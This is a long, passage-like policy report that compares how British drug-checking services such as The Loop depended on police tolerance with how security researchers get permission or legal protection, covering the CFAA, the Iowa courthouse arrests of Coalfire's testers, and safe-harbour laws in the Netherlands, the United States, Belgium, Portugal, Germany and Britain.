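Measham recalls that most people in the field thought drug checking in Britain would require legislation. The Loop began without involving the public, analysing drugs that medics, welfare staff and police had collected at nightclubs from 2013 and at festivals from 2014. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for drug law, knew about the early testing at Manchester's Warehouse Project club nights, although The Conversation described it as "below the radar". The ministry lent The Loop an infrared spectrometer for its first event, and Home Office chemists explained how to use it. The machine identifies a substance within minutes by the infrared light the substance absorbs.

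Police officers, health officials and journalists toured the laboratory. By the time The Loop wanted to test drugs for the public, many of the people whose permission it needed had seen the work and used the results.

Britain's first public drug-checking service opened in July 2016 at the Secret Garden Party, a festival for up to 25,000 people. Dazed's *British festival becomes first to offer public drug testing* reported that Steve Rolles of the campaign group Transform Drug Policy Foundation had helped to negotiate it. Cambridgeshire Police fully supported the service.

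*Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field* (Measham, 2019) describes how the testing worked. Visitors sealed a pill or a few milligrams of powder in a bag and dropped it into a locked amnesty bin. Chemists behind a screen emptied the bin and tested the contents. About an hour later, the visitors returned for a consultation of 15 to 20 minutes with a health worker, who also offered to take any other drugs they no longer wanted. The police destroyed the drugs they handed over.

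Under this design, The Loop never handed a drug back, which removed the most dangerous step in the Dutch procedure. Measham compares its position when taking in unwanted drugs to that of festival security guards who confiscate drugs. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act provides a defence for people who take possession of a drug to deliver it to someone lawfully entitled to hold it. This defence fits surrendered pills well, but it fits less well when chemists accept a pill to analyse it for its owner, and for that step they depended much more on police restraint.

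Advice could also be an offence, because the Serious Crime Act 2007 prohibits encouraging or assisting a crime. The Loop's partners therefore preferred the term "safety testing" to "drug checking", which reminded them of a checklist. Health workers began each consultation with a scripted warning that all drug use carries risks and that the service did not encourage or facilitate it.

### What the agreements covered

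The tent stood in what Measham calls a police-negotiated "tolerance zone", where officers would not enforce the drug laws in the usual way. The police also agreed to destroy surrendered drugs. In return, The Loop shared its results with the police, security staff, paramedics and welfare workers at daily meetings. Festival managers and police helped circulate warnings, and local authorities and public health officials took part too. At the Canadian festival Shambhala, by contrast, the testing service does not pass its results directly to the police.

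Measham does not quote the terms of the agreement. Her account leaves it unclear where the zone ended and whether officers could use the results to look for dealers. She also does not mention any promise to the chemists that would have still applied under a new police chief.

Better drafting could not have closed every gap. Half of the people who used the service had smuggled their drugs past the entrance search, and anyone who kept some had to carry them back across the festival site. Police tolerance did not make their possession lawful or bind the Home Office, which responded to the public service by repeating that the priority should be to prevent drug use altogether. Measham credits senior figures in the police and government with taking "a degree of professional risk". Relying on their willingness to do so makes the arrangement fragile, because their successors may not want to take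 the same risk.

The tolerance held for three summers. In 2017 The Loop tested more than 2,000 samples at three festivals. It also ran pilots in two city centres, where it received 171 substances on five dates and held 144 consultations (Measham, 2020, *City checking*). The Home Office later insisted on licences.

### What visitors did with their results

Measham's study of the 2016 festival covers 247 samples and 230 consultations. Visitors usually came in groups of four, so about 900 people heard the advice. Nearly a fifth of the samples were not what the seller had claimed. The table shows how many visitors then handed over more drugs for destruction.

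| Test result | Consultations | Handed over more drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| Not as sold | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| Visitor did not know what it was sold as | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| All | 230 | 49 | 21% |

These figures record what people did in front of staff, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. An earlier review that Measham cites found disposal rates from 4 to 76 per cent, and many studies in this field relied on stated intentions or memory. The large difference between 9 and 67 per cent strongly suggests that the test result influenced the decision. The true disposal rate may have been higher, because some visitors probably left most of their drugs in their tents and threw them away later.

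However, the number of disposals is a poor measure of harm avoided. Ten samples were plaster of Paris or brown sugar, and someone who gives up either has mainly lost money. Some visitors may also have bought replacements. Two said they would take their drugs back to the dealer to complain or ask for a refund.

Drug-related hospital admissions from the festival fell from 19 in 2015 to one in 2016. Measham says the study cannot determine whether testing contributed, because it could not control for other causes. The festival's paramedics had become more confident about treating drug cases on site, which would reduce admissions even if just as many people fell ill. Other admissions rose from 40 to 49 over the same period, so a change in how staff classified patients could also explain part of the fall.

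The study had no comparison group, and Measham was evaluating a service she had helped create. Measham and Simmons (2022) declare in *Who uses drug checking services?*, a study of the 2018 festivals, that they were both unpaid staff of The Loop. The counts may still be accurate, but an independent team should repeat the work.

A systematic review by Maghsoudi, Tanguay and colleagues, *Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (2021), identified eight studies that reported drug disposal. Researchers observed the disposal in five studies and relied on users' accounts in the other three. Unexpected results again made disposal more common.

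The review also covers a Canadian study of 1,411 drug checks at a supervised injection site, summarised in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Checking Services*. When the test found fentanyl, a powerful opioid, the odds that a client planned to use less than usual were about nine times higher. Clients who planned to use less had 59 per cent lower odds of overdosing (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 82 per cent). This is the closest evidence to a health outcome, but the study was cross-sectional and did not assign anyone to use less, so clients who planned to cut down may have been more careful in other ways.

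Measham wrote in 2024 that evaluations in Europe, North America and Australasia were converging on the finding that most people throw away substances they do not want, and a significant minority take less when they learn that a drug is strong. The Dutch government still wanted better evidence, and in a letter to the Tweede Kamer it proposed studying whether DIMS's advice changes behaviour. The study would include drug users who do not visit the service.

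### Deaths and the appearance of safety

Supporters often cite a pink tablet with a Superman logo. In December 2014 DIMS found it contained 173 milligrams of PMMA, a drug more toxic than MDMA, and no MDMA. A national warning followed within a day, and the Netherlands reported no deaths from the tablet. In Britain, which had no comparable warning system, four people died after taking similar pills.

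The warning may well have saved lives, but comparing one batch in two countries gives only weak evidence. Nobody knows how many of the tablets were on sale in each country, or how many people would have taken them without the warning. Trimbos-instituut itself says that it is very difficult to conclude with certainty that drug checking saves lives. Festival deaths are also too rare to show whether it does. Britain had six in 2016, the highest number on record, so one festival without a death is almost no evidence that drug checking prevented any.

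Critics worry that a test will make a dangerous drug look safe. The psychiatrist Adam Winstock and two colleagues warned in 2001 of an "artificial shine of safety", and the Dutch motion against on-site testing made a similar objection. The worry is reasonable, because even a correctly dosed ecstasy tablet can kill. DIMS forbids its testers to describe any drug as safe. Brunt, who works for DIMS, argues plausibly that a proper consultation removes the false sense of security, but offers little direct evidence.

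The evidence on whether testing draws people into drug use is better. Brunt cites research in three European cities that found that people who used testing services did not take more drugs than those who didn't, and that the services did not lead non-users to start. National drug use did not rise after countries introduced testing, although a small service would be unlikely to change a national figure. Few visitors are complete beginners. Of 1,530 people surveyed at Dutch services in 2018, only 0.7 per cent had never taken any of the 20 drugs listed.

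These findings do not fully answer the objection, which also applies to experienced users whose drugs are what they expected. At the 2016 festival, 71 per cent of visitors had drugs that were what they expected, and nine out of ten of these visitors handed nothing over. Some planned to take less or spread out their doses after learning that their drugs were strong. Measham did not follow the others to see whether a reassuring result led them to take more.

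## Security researchers and the system owner's permission, 2000 to 2021

A computer's owner can usually make a break-in test lawful by agreeing to it, so security researchers looked mainly to the companies and agencies whose systems they tested to protect them. The Loop had to depend on police restraint because no festival organiser could make it lawful for a chemist to hold someone else's ecstasy.

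### Unauthorised access and circumvention

A researcher who suspects that a website exposes its customers' records can often confirm it only by requesting someone else's record. In the United States, that request may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, and victims with large enough losses can also sue. It has no exception for people who mean to help, and the Justice Department did not tell prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith researchers until 2022.

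Congress did not define "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and for years courts disagreed about whether violating a website's terms of use could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court ruled that people exceed their authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. This helped researchers who open an ordinary account and then violate the site's terms. But the Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

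Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls it nor has consent from someone who does, and good motives are no defence. On New Year's Eve 2004 Daniel Cuthbert, a London security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal online, began to suspect the site was a fraud, and typed an address designed to reach directories outside its public pages. A court convicted him the next year and fined him £400.

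Researchers who buy a product and test it at home may instead violate copyright law. Section 1201, which Congress added to US copyright law in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of films and music, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the encryption on a printer's built-in software may count as such a measure. Copyright holders can seek damages and a court order to stop the research.

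An early dispute under this law concerned publication. In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to remove digital watermarks it was considering using to control copying. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University succeeded. Before the team could present its paper in April 2001, the industry warned that disclosing the results would exceed what the invitation permitted and could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it in August.

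Several other laws can apply to the same piece of work. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) also covers ordinary copyright and contract law, which matters because many software licences forbid taking the program apart to see how it works. A white paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, adds export controls (CDT, 2017). A manufacturer can waive its own claims under its licence and copyright, but not export controls or the privacy rights of customers whose messages a test might intercept.

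### Contracts, disclosure policies and bug bounties

The most detailed form of permission is a contract for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. The client and the testers agree which systems are in scope, when testing may happen and which methods are forbidden. Testers who enter buildings also carry a letter with the phone numbers of people who can vouch for them. The client pays, chooses the targets and usually controls the report, so this arrangement suits an owner who wants to find weaknesses in its systems more than a researcher who wants to warn the public about them.

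In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a system's owner lists the systems that anyone may test, the methods it prohibits and an address for reports. Such policies commonly forbid disrupting the service or looking at more personal data than is needed to prove the flaw, and ask researchers to allow time for a repair before they publish. Prosecutors can still act if a company only promises not to sue, but authorising the research removes an element of the crime.

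A bug bounty adds payment. The browser company Netscape offered one in 1995, and by the 2010s firms such as HackerOne were running them for many clients. The payment can come with new conditions. In 2017 the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty before it had published clear terms. The researcher Kevin Finisterre reported that the company had left private keys exposed online, and DJI offered him $30,000. He turned it down after disputing terms that he thought would restrict what he could say and receiving a letter from DJI that mentioned the CFAA.

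Disputes like this seem to be uncommon at companies with established programmes. *Security Research Threats*, an online guide for researchers, advises that a company with an extensive and well-managed programme will almost never take legal action. That is probably true, but partly because companies that are more likely to threaten researchers have less reason to publish a policy promising not to.

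In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01. The directive required civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy within 180 days. Each agency had to treat good-faith attempts to follow its policy as authorised and promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over them. The policy could initially cover just one internet-facing system, but had to cover all of them within two years. Agencies could not require researchers to give their names or limit testing to US citizens, and they could ask researchers to delay publication only for a reasonable, limited time.

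The directive made permission the default for a large group of system owners, so researchers did not have to apply for it. But each agency could give permission only on its own behalf. If a third party sued over research that had followed the policy, the agency promised under CISA's model wording only to make it known that it had authorised the research.

### Seventy-five requests for permission

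Software companies had argued that researchers did not need more legal protection because almost all companies already had ways of working with them. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, tested this claim by contacting 75 companies that sold consumer electronics or software in the United States, from start-ups to some of the country's largest firms. They picked one product from each company, such as a smart-home device, a printer or a drone.

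Four established researchers sent the requests from their own email accounts. Two were professors, and two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union. Each asked for permission to "evaluate, alter, and potentially circumvent security mechanisms" for legitimate research. About half the emails mentioned section 1201. If a company did not reply, three of the four sent a registered letter to its lawyers. Three other researchers had agreed to take part but withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with.

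| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Permission granted | 15 |
| Permission refused | 5 |
| Discussion began but reached no decision | 10 |
| Researchers ended the exchange, usually after a request for a phone call | 6 |
| No reply | 39 |
| Total | 75 |

Of the 15 companies that agreed, 13 set conditions. Twelve asked for advance warning of the findings, in one case at least 60 days before publication. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. One approval took eight months. A researcher who accepted every condition would have been safer from a lawsuit but might not have been able to publish anything about several of these companies.

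In the main comparison by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, professors obtained permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. This left out six companies with which the team had ended the exchange and 16 that were contacted only by email and did not reply. With those included, the figures were 13 of 38 and 2 of 37. Mentioning section 1201 made no statistically significant difference.

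The gap is large, but affiliation may not explain all of it. Companies with a published disclosure policy seemed more willing to agree, though the difference was not statistically significant. These companies made up 15 of the professors' 33 and 3 of the independents' 20. The professors also received four replies to letters, while the American independent researcher sent none. With two people in each group, personal reputation could matter as much as university affiliation.

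The study may also understate how willing companies were. Nine asked for a phone call, a reasonable request before waiving legal rights. The researchers kept to email so that the exchanges would be comparable. Three of the nine still agreed, and the other six stopped replying. Even if all six had agreed, fewer than a third of the 75 companies would have given permission. The most common outcome was no reply, which leaves a researcher without permission after the company has learned of the plan.

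### What legal threats do to research

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. They invited 1,369 and analysed answers from 110. About half had feared legal action over their research, and about half of those had changed or abandoned a project as a result. Companies or copyright owners had threatened 22 per cent with legal action, but only two respondents had been defendants in court. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.

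Only about 8 per cent of those invited ended up in the sample, and someone who has received a lawyer's letter has more reason than most to answer such a survey, so the 22 per cent is a poor guide to how common threats are. The survey is more useful for showing how frightened researchers responded. Many dropped the target. Others had already found a flaw and kept quiet about it. One destroyed the notes, and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Some passed their findings anonymously to a journalist. A threat meant to protect a product can therefore leave its maker unaware of a flaw that a criminal may also find.

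Some researchers instead published because of the threat. Others were out of reach of a lawsuit, including one who told a company it was welcome to sue a private person in Russia.

Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that the researchers interviewed were often unsure what they could do on someone else's system or how much legal weight its terms of service carried. Some went through intermediaries, and some did not disclose their findings publicly. Researchers interviewed for an article in Lawfare doubted that recent improvements would last, because many rested on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

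### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

Unlike most of these researchers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had a signed contract and a letter to prove it. They worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security company that Iowa's state court administration had hired in 2015 and again in 2019 to test the courts' computers and buildings. The sites included the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

The contract allowed the two men to pose as staff, follow employees through doors and pick locks, but not to force doors open or try to subvert alarms (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). One clause allowed physical tests "during the day and evening", but another limited testing to between 6 am and 6 pm Mountain time, which is not Iowa's time zone. The client gave the testers a letter of authorisation signed by three state employees and asked Coalfire not to warn local police, since part of the purpose was to see how they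 would respond.

The letter worked at first. A state trooper who found the men in the Iowa Judicial Branch Building checked their authorisation and let them continue, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). They left a business card on the desk of an employee, who congratulated them in the morning.

The testers reached the Adel courthouse around midnight on 10 September 2019 and found a door unlocked. They closed it and let it lock, then reopened it by slipping a piece of plastic through the gap, set off the alarm and waited. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. It presents the testers' side of the later lawsuit and draws heavily on police body-camera video. A sergeant read the letter and phoned one of its signatories, who said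 he thought it covered the situation. At 12.54 am a deputy told the men they were free to go. They stayed to chat, and the deputies asked how to get a job like theirs.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about two minutes later. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and within a minute he was arranging their arrest. They spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglar's tools. A magistrate raised bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the state courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

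### Who could authorise the entry

Some of Leonard's objections concerned the scope of the contract. He thought that using a tool on the door amounted to forcing it, and he accused the men of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. KrebsOnSecurity also relayed a report that one contact on the letter had not answered the phone and that another did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. That report conflicts with the testers' account of the sergeant's call.

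*Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* (McAndrew, 2019) quotes an email to Iowa's sheriffs in which Leonard also objected that the building belonged to the county's taxpayers and that the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in". Better drafting could have settled the arguments about doors and hours, but not this objection, because the county was not a party to the contract and nobody had asked for its permission. The state trooper had accepted the state's permission to enter a state building, while in Adel a county officer was deciding whether to accept the state's permission to enter a county building.

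Leonard's position had some basis but was not clearly right. The county owned and guarded the courthouse. The state courts used it rent-free, and a committee of court and county staff, chaired by a judge, discussed its security. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of every courthouse, relying on its constitutional power over the district courts. A law firm that the courts hired to investigate concluded that the state appeared to control security in the areas it oversaw, such as courtrooms, but that its power over the rest of a county courthouse was unclear.

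The court administration did little to defend the permission it had given. It said it had not intended the work to include "the forced entry into a building" (SC Magazine, *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*), and its information technology staff told state senators that the men had exceeded the contract (Associated Press, 2019). The law firm found no deception by either side. It blamed ambiguous wording and poor supervision, and thought the greatest failure was that neither the administrators nor Coalfire had considered the effect on the counties.

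The chief justice apologised to the senators. Associated Press (2019) reported that on 10 October he banned physical break-ins at courthouses and any entry by testers outside business hours. He also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve it personally, with input from sheriffs. Consulting the sheriffs addressed the cause of the arrests. But the bans mean that the courts can no longer test how their buildings would withstand a burglar at night, and De Mercurio and Wynn argue that such restrictions create blind spots.

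### The dropped charges and the settlement

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in late October and dropped them on 30 January 2020, but McAndrew, Coalfire's chief executive, said the arrests would remain in a federal database. He had earlier said that in hundreds of similar jobs, a letter and a call to the client had always been enough to get his employees released. He now admitted that the company had not understood that the state owned some things in the courthouse and the county owned others. He expected Coalfire to insist in future that police know about tests of public buildings beforehand. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, put more of the blame on Coalfire and argued that testing companies should make sure that the city, the state and the building's owner all agree.

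DeMercurio and Wynn sued Dallas County and Leonard. On 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to drop the case, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) gives the same sum and adds that Leonard still maintained the testers had acted illegally.

The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. The payment suggests that the county saw a serious risk of losing at trial, but the settlement did not decide whether the state could authorise entry to a county courthouse at night. Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. The county paid for its part in it, but state law gave the court administration, which had issued the disputed permission, immunity from such a claim.

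## Prosecution policies and statutory defences for security research, 2013 to 2026

Researchers can't get an owner's consent if the owner doesn't answer, and more than half of the companies in the 2017 permission experiment never did. Consent is also hard to get for a product such as a car, which contains components from many manufacturers. A tester needs permission from all of them, as Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from Germany's computer science society. From 2013, some governments began to protect researchers who had no consent. The Netherlands and the United States told prosecutors when not to prosecute, while Belgium and Portugal changed the law.

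### The Dutch criteria

In January 2013 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre published a guideline on reporting security flaws. It encouraged organisations to adopt a disclosure policy and to promise not to file a police report against anyone who followed it. Researchers were to report quickly, take no more data than they needed to prove the flaw, and avoid methods such as leaving a back door in the system. The researcher and the organisation would agree on a publication date, and the guideline suggested waiting 60 days for software flaws and six months for hardware flaws, which take longer to fix.

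The guideline did not change the criminal law, so in March the country's chief prosecutors wrote to their staff about how to apply it. In principle, prosecutors would take no action against a researcher who had followed the owner's policy. In other cases, they would consider whether the researcher had served a substantial public interest, had acted proportionately, and had no less intrusive way to reach the same goal.

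A Dutch court had used similar tests a month earlier. Henk Krol, a politician, had used someone else's password to open patient records at a medical laboratory and show how poorly it protected them. The court accepted that exposing the weakness could serve the public, but it fined Krol €750 because he had opened and printed more records than he needed and had gone to the media too soon.

In October 2020 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, reported that he had logged in to Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password. The White House denied it, and Twitter said it had seen no evidence. Dutch prosecutors concluded in December that Gevers had got in and that he met the criteria for an ethical hacker, so they did not charge him. Their decision could not bind prosecutors in the United States, where Trump was then president.

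Dutch courts hold prosecutors to their published policies, including those on coffee shops, so a researcher can rely on the letter more than on an informal assurance. But its criteria are broad, so a researcher who enters a system without an invitation finds out only afterwards whether a prosecutor considers the method proportionate.

### The American charging policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The instruction appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual for prosecutors that deals with the act. Its definition, which it takes from a 2021 copyright ruling, has three parts:

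- The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The researcher works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher uses what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer.

The definition excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner. It sets no deadline for reporting and does not require the researcher to ask anyone before publishing. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before they charge anyone under the act. To proceed against that section's written advice, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General.

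The policy also addresses whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, a question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. For its own prosecutions, the department mostly decided that it cannot. Prosecutors may not bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. However, the department does treat access as unauthorised once the owner has clearly revoked permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the researcher has received and understood. A company can therefore still withdraw a researcher's authorisation by sending such a letter, and the researcher must then rely on the good-faith instruction.

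That instruction gives researchers little legal protection. The policy's last paragraph says that nobody may rely on it to create a right enforceable in court. The policy also does not declare the research lawful, so it is a poor basis for a defence of entrapment by estoppel. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could drop the policy and charge a researcher for work done while it was in force.

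The policy does not bind the states, which have their own computer-crime laws. In October 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' social security numbers in the source code of a state website. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges, but a federal policy would not have required that, nor could it have prevented the Iowa arrests. The policy also has no effect on civil claims under the act and so gives researchers no firm assurance against liability, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

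The policy outlasted the change of president in 2025. The department's website now labels the 2022 announcement as archived, but in May 2026 the manual still contained the policy in its original wording.

### Belgium's defence and its deadlines

In February 2023 Belgium became, according to its cybersecurity agency, the first European country with a comprehensive national safe harbour for ethical hackers (PortSwigger, *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*). The safe harbour covers systems in Belgium whether or not their owners have a disclosure policy. The first version called for researchers to report as soon as possible. A law of 26 April 2024 replaced it and set exact deadlines.

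Under the current procedure, as explained by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), a researcher must send a short notice to both the owner and the CCB within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw. A full report, with the steps needed to reproduce the flaw, must follow within 72 hours of the discovery. Both periods start when the researcher should reasonably have known about the flaw, allowing time to investigate and confirm it. Anyone who misses a deadline loses the protection.

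The researcher may do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists. Depending on the circumstances, that can include unauthorised access, copying data, intercepting communications and possessing hacking tools. The CCB says that methods such as phishing, malware, brute-force password guessing and flooding a service with traffic may be disproportionate. Once researchers have proved the flaw on a small scale, they may not explore how much further it leads. This rule protects the owner's data but can leave the owner unsure how serious the flaw is.

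Researchers may not ask for money unless they agreed on a reward beforehand, for instance through a bug bounty. They need a written agreement before they start testing the systems of some bodies, including the police, the intelligence services, the courts and major nuclear sites. An organisation's disclosure policy can serve as that agreement.

The limits on publication are the most contentious part. A researcher needs the CCB's consent to reveal anything that would identify the organisation, the system or the specific flaw. The CCB weighs the severity of the flaw, whether the owner has fixed it, and how likely others are to find it. If the CCB has not decided within 90 days of a formal request, the researcher may assume it has no objection.

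One of the people who started the Dutch disclosure policy has clashed with the Belgian system. The programme of WHY2025 (2025), a Dutch hacker camp, describes the speaker's complaint that a foreign government threatened to revoke permission to discuss "the existence of an abstract vulnerability class". Guidance from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) allows researchers to discuss types of flaw in general terms. The programme gives only the speaker's side, but the dispute shows how much discretion an agency gains when researchers need its consent to publish.

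The CCB reviews whether a researcher met the conditions for the defence, sometimes together with prosecutors, but the judicial authorities make the final decision. The CCB therefore advises researchers to keep a log of what they did, and to report before the owner starts blocking them or the police open an investigation. The log can prove that a report was on time but, like a drug checker's record of samples, it can also be used as evidence of an offence. A researcher who meets all the conditions is protected under both criminal and civil law, but only in Belgium. Testing a website whose servers are partly in another country may expose the researcher to that country's law.

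### Portugal's provision

Portugal added a similar defence to its cybercrime law in a decree published on 4 December 2025. The decree came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* translates the new article as covering acts "not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity".

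The researcher must be looking for flaws that they did not create, and must report them immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not seek any economic advantage beyond their normal pay, break data-protection law, disrupt a service or do more than the test requires. Phishing and denial-of-service attacks are always excluded. The researcher must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

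The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Netherlands | United States | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Prosecution policy | Prosecution policy | Statute | Statute |
| Reporting deadline | As soon as possible | None | 24 hours, then 72 hours for the full report | Immediately |
| Limit on methods | Proportionate, with no milder route available | Designed to avoid harm | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, with some methods banned |
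| Payment | Rewards at the owner's discretion | No extortion | None unless agreed beforehand | Normal pay only |
| Publication | By agreement with the owner | No set rule | With the agency's consent | Data obtained stays confidential |

The statutes offer firmer protection than prosecution policies but set stricter conditions. An American researcher who studies a flaw for three weeks before telling the owner may still be acting in good faith under the federal policy, but the same delay could forfeit the defence in Belgium. A hobbyist who works on weekends and doesn't know about the 24-hour rule is more likely to make that mistake than a security company with a lawyer.

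### Reform stalls in Germany

Under German law, anyone who bypasses a security measure to reach data not meant for them faces up to three years in prison, whatever their motive. According to Petersen and colleagues, a person who reports a flaw therefore also confesses to an offence. A separate section of the law covers making and distributing programs intended for such break-ins, which can include tools that defenders use.

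The best-known case began in 2021, when an IT specialist investigated software from Modern Solution, a company serving online retailers. He found a plain-text password and discovered that it opened a database of customers' details. The regional court in Aachen ruled in 2023 that even a password stored in plain text counted as a special security measure. A local court then fined him €3,000, and his appeals failed.

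Prosecutors do not pursue every such case. In 2021 the Christian Democratic Union, one of Germany's largest parties, filed a criminal complaint after the researcher Lilith Wittmann reported a serious flaw in its campaign app. *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) recounts that she had given the party time to fix the flaw before it became public. Prosecutors dropped the case because the app had not protected the data at all. On this reading of the law, researchers face more legal risk if the system they expose had even very weak security.

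Germany's justice ministry drafted a reform in 2024 to separate security research from conduct that deserves punishment, and to raise penalties for serious attacks on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). Access would no longer have counted as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find and report a flaw and the access was necessary to find it. The draft did not change the section on hacking tools. The Chaos Computer Club, the country's main hackers' association, warned of a "dangerous gray area", according to heise online's *CCC*.

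The government fell before the draft reached parliament. Its successor promised legal certainty for security researchers in its coalition agreement, but in August 2026 Rudl described this as still only a vague statement of intent. The reform remains delayed even though the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency has called for decriminalisation and, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*, the car makers' association wants work on it to resume.

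### A narrow British proposal

Since 2020, campaigners have pressed Britain to reform the Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a statutory defence for researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister*. The King's Speech in May 2026 announced plans to amend the act.

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the planned safeguards, citing people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without checking whether it was real, although owners routinely ask for proof before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people held that accreditation, 0.4 per cent of a workforce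 of nearly 70,000.

Accredited researchers would also have to run the tests personally, which would rule out the usual practice of having senior testers supervise junior staff. The plans did not say whether a test run by an AI agent would count. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, objected that rules tied to qualifications "criminalise the individual, not the act".

Under this form of the defence, a researcher would first have to earn accreditation, as with a licence, and if prosecuted would still have to persuade a court that the test stayed within the rules.

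For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' judgement. When one researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation raised the matter with a senior police officer, the officer said not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups replied that a company cannot buy insurance or instruct its employees based on such an assurance.

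The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal. Ministers also postponed Britain's wider cyber strategy in July, amid Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister, and officials delayed it again in November, to 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

### Objections from prosecutors and owners

Prosecutors worry that criminals caught hacking will claim to be doing research, and the British government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. Industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals. This reply is weak because hackers may have looked for loopholes even if no country has reported difficulty, and because Germany gives researchers little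 protection.

Belgium's deadlines are a better answer because an intruder who has told nobody after 24 hours cannot use the defence, however sincere they seem in court. A thief could still copy a customer database and then report a flaw within the deadline, so the defence also needs a limit on methods.

Petersen and colleagues would instead make intent to harm part of the German offence, so that the researcher would not have to prove good intentions. This would help honest people who report late or fill in the wrong form. But it could also excuse someone who reads strangers' medical files out of curiosity. Krol's case suggests that a proportionality test handles such behaviour better.

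Patrick Schönowski of the Deutscher Mittelstandsbund, a German association of small and medium-sized businesses, warns that an uninvited hacker may alter or publish data and damage a company's reputation. He adds that smaller firms may lack the money to fix a security flaw. Petersen and colleagues reply that criminals or foreign states may already know about the flaw, and that suing the person who reported it does not repair it. They also want flaws published only after the repair, or as a last resort if the company does nothing. Their argument against secrecy is persuasive, but it does not help a small firm that cannot afford the repair.

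Another objection in Portugal was that a test might expose people's messages or records. Before the reform, ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* asked whether the legislature was ready to make exceptions to the rule that a judge must approve intrusions on private communications. The Portuguese and Belgian rules address this concern by limiting what a researcher may do with personal data and requiring its deletion.

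### Effects on reports and prosecutions

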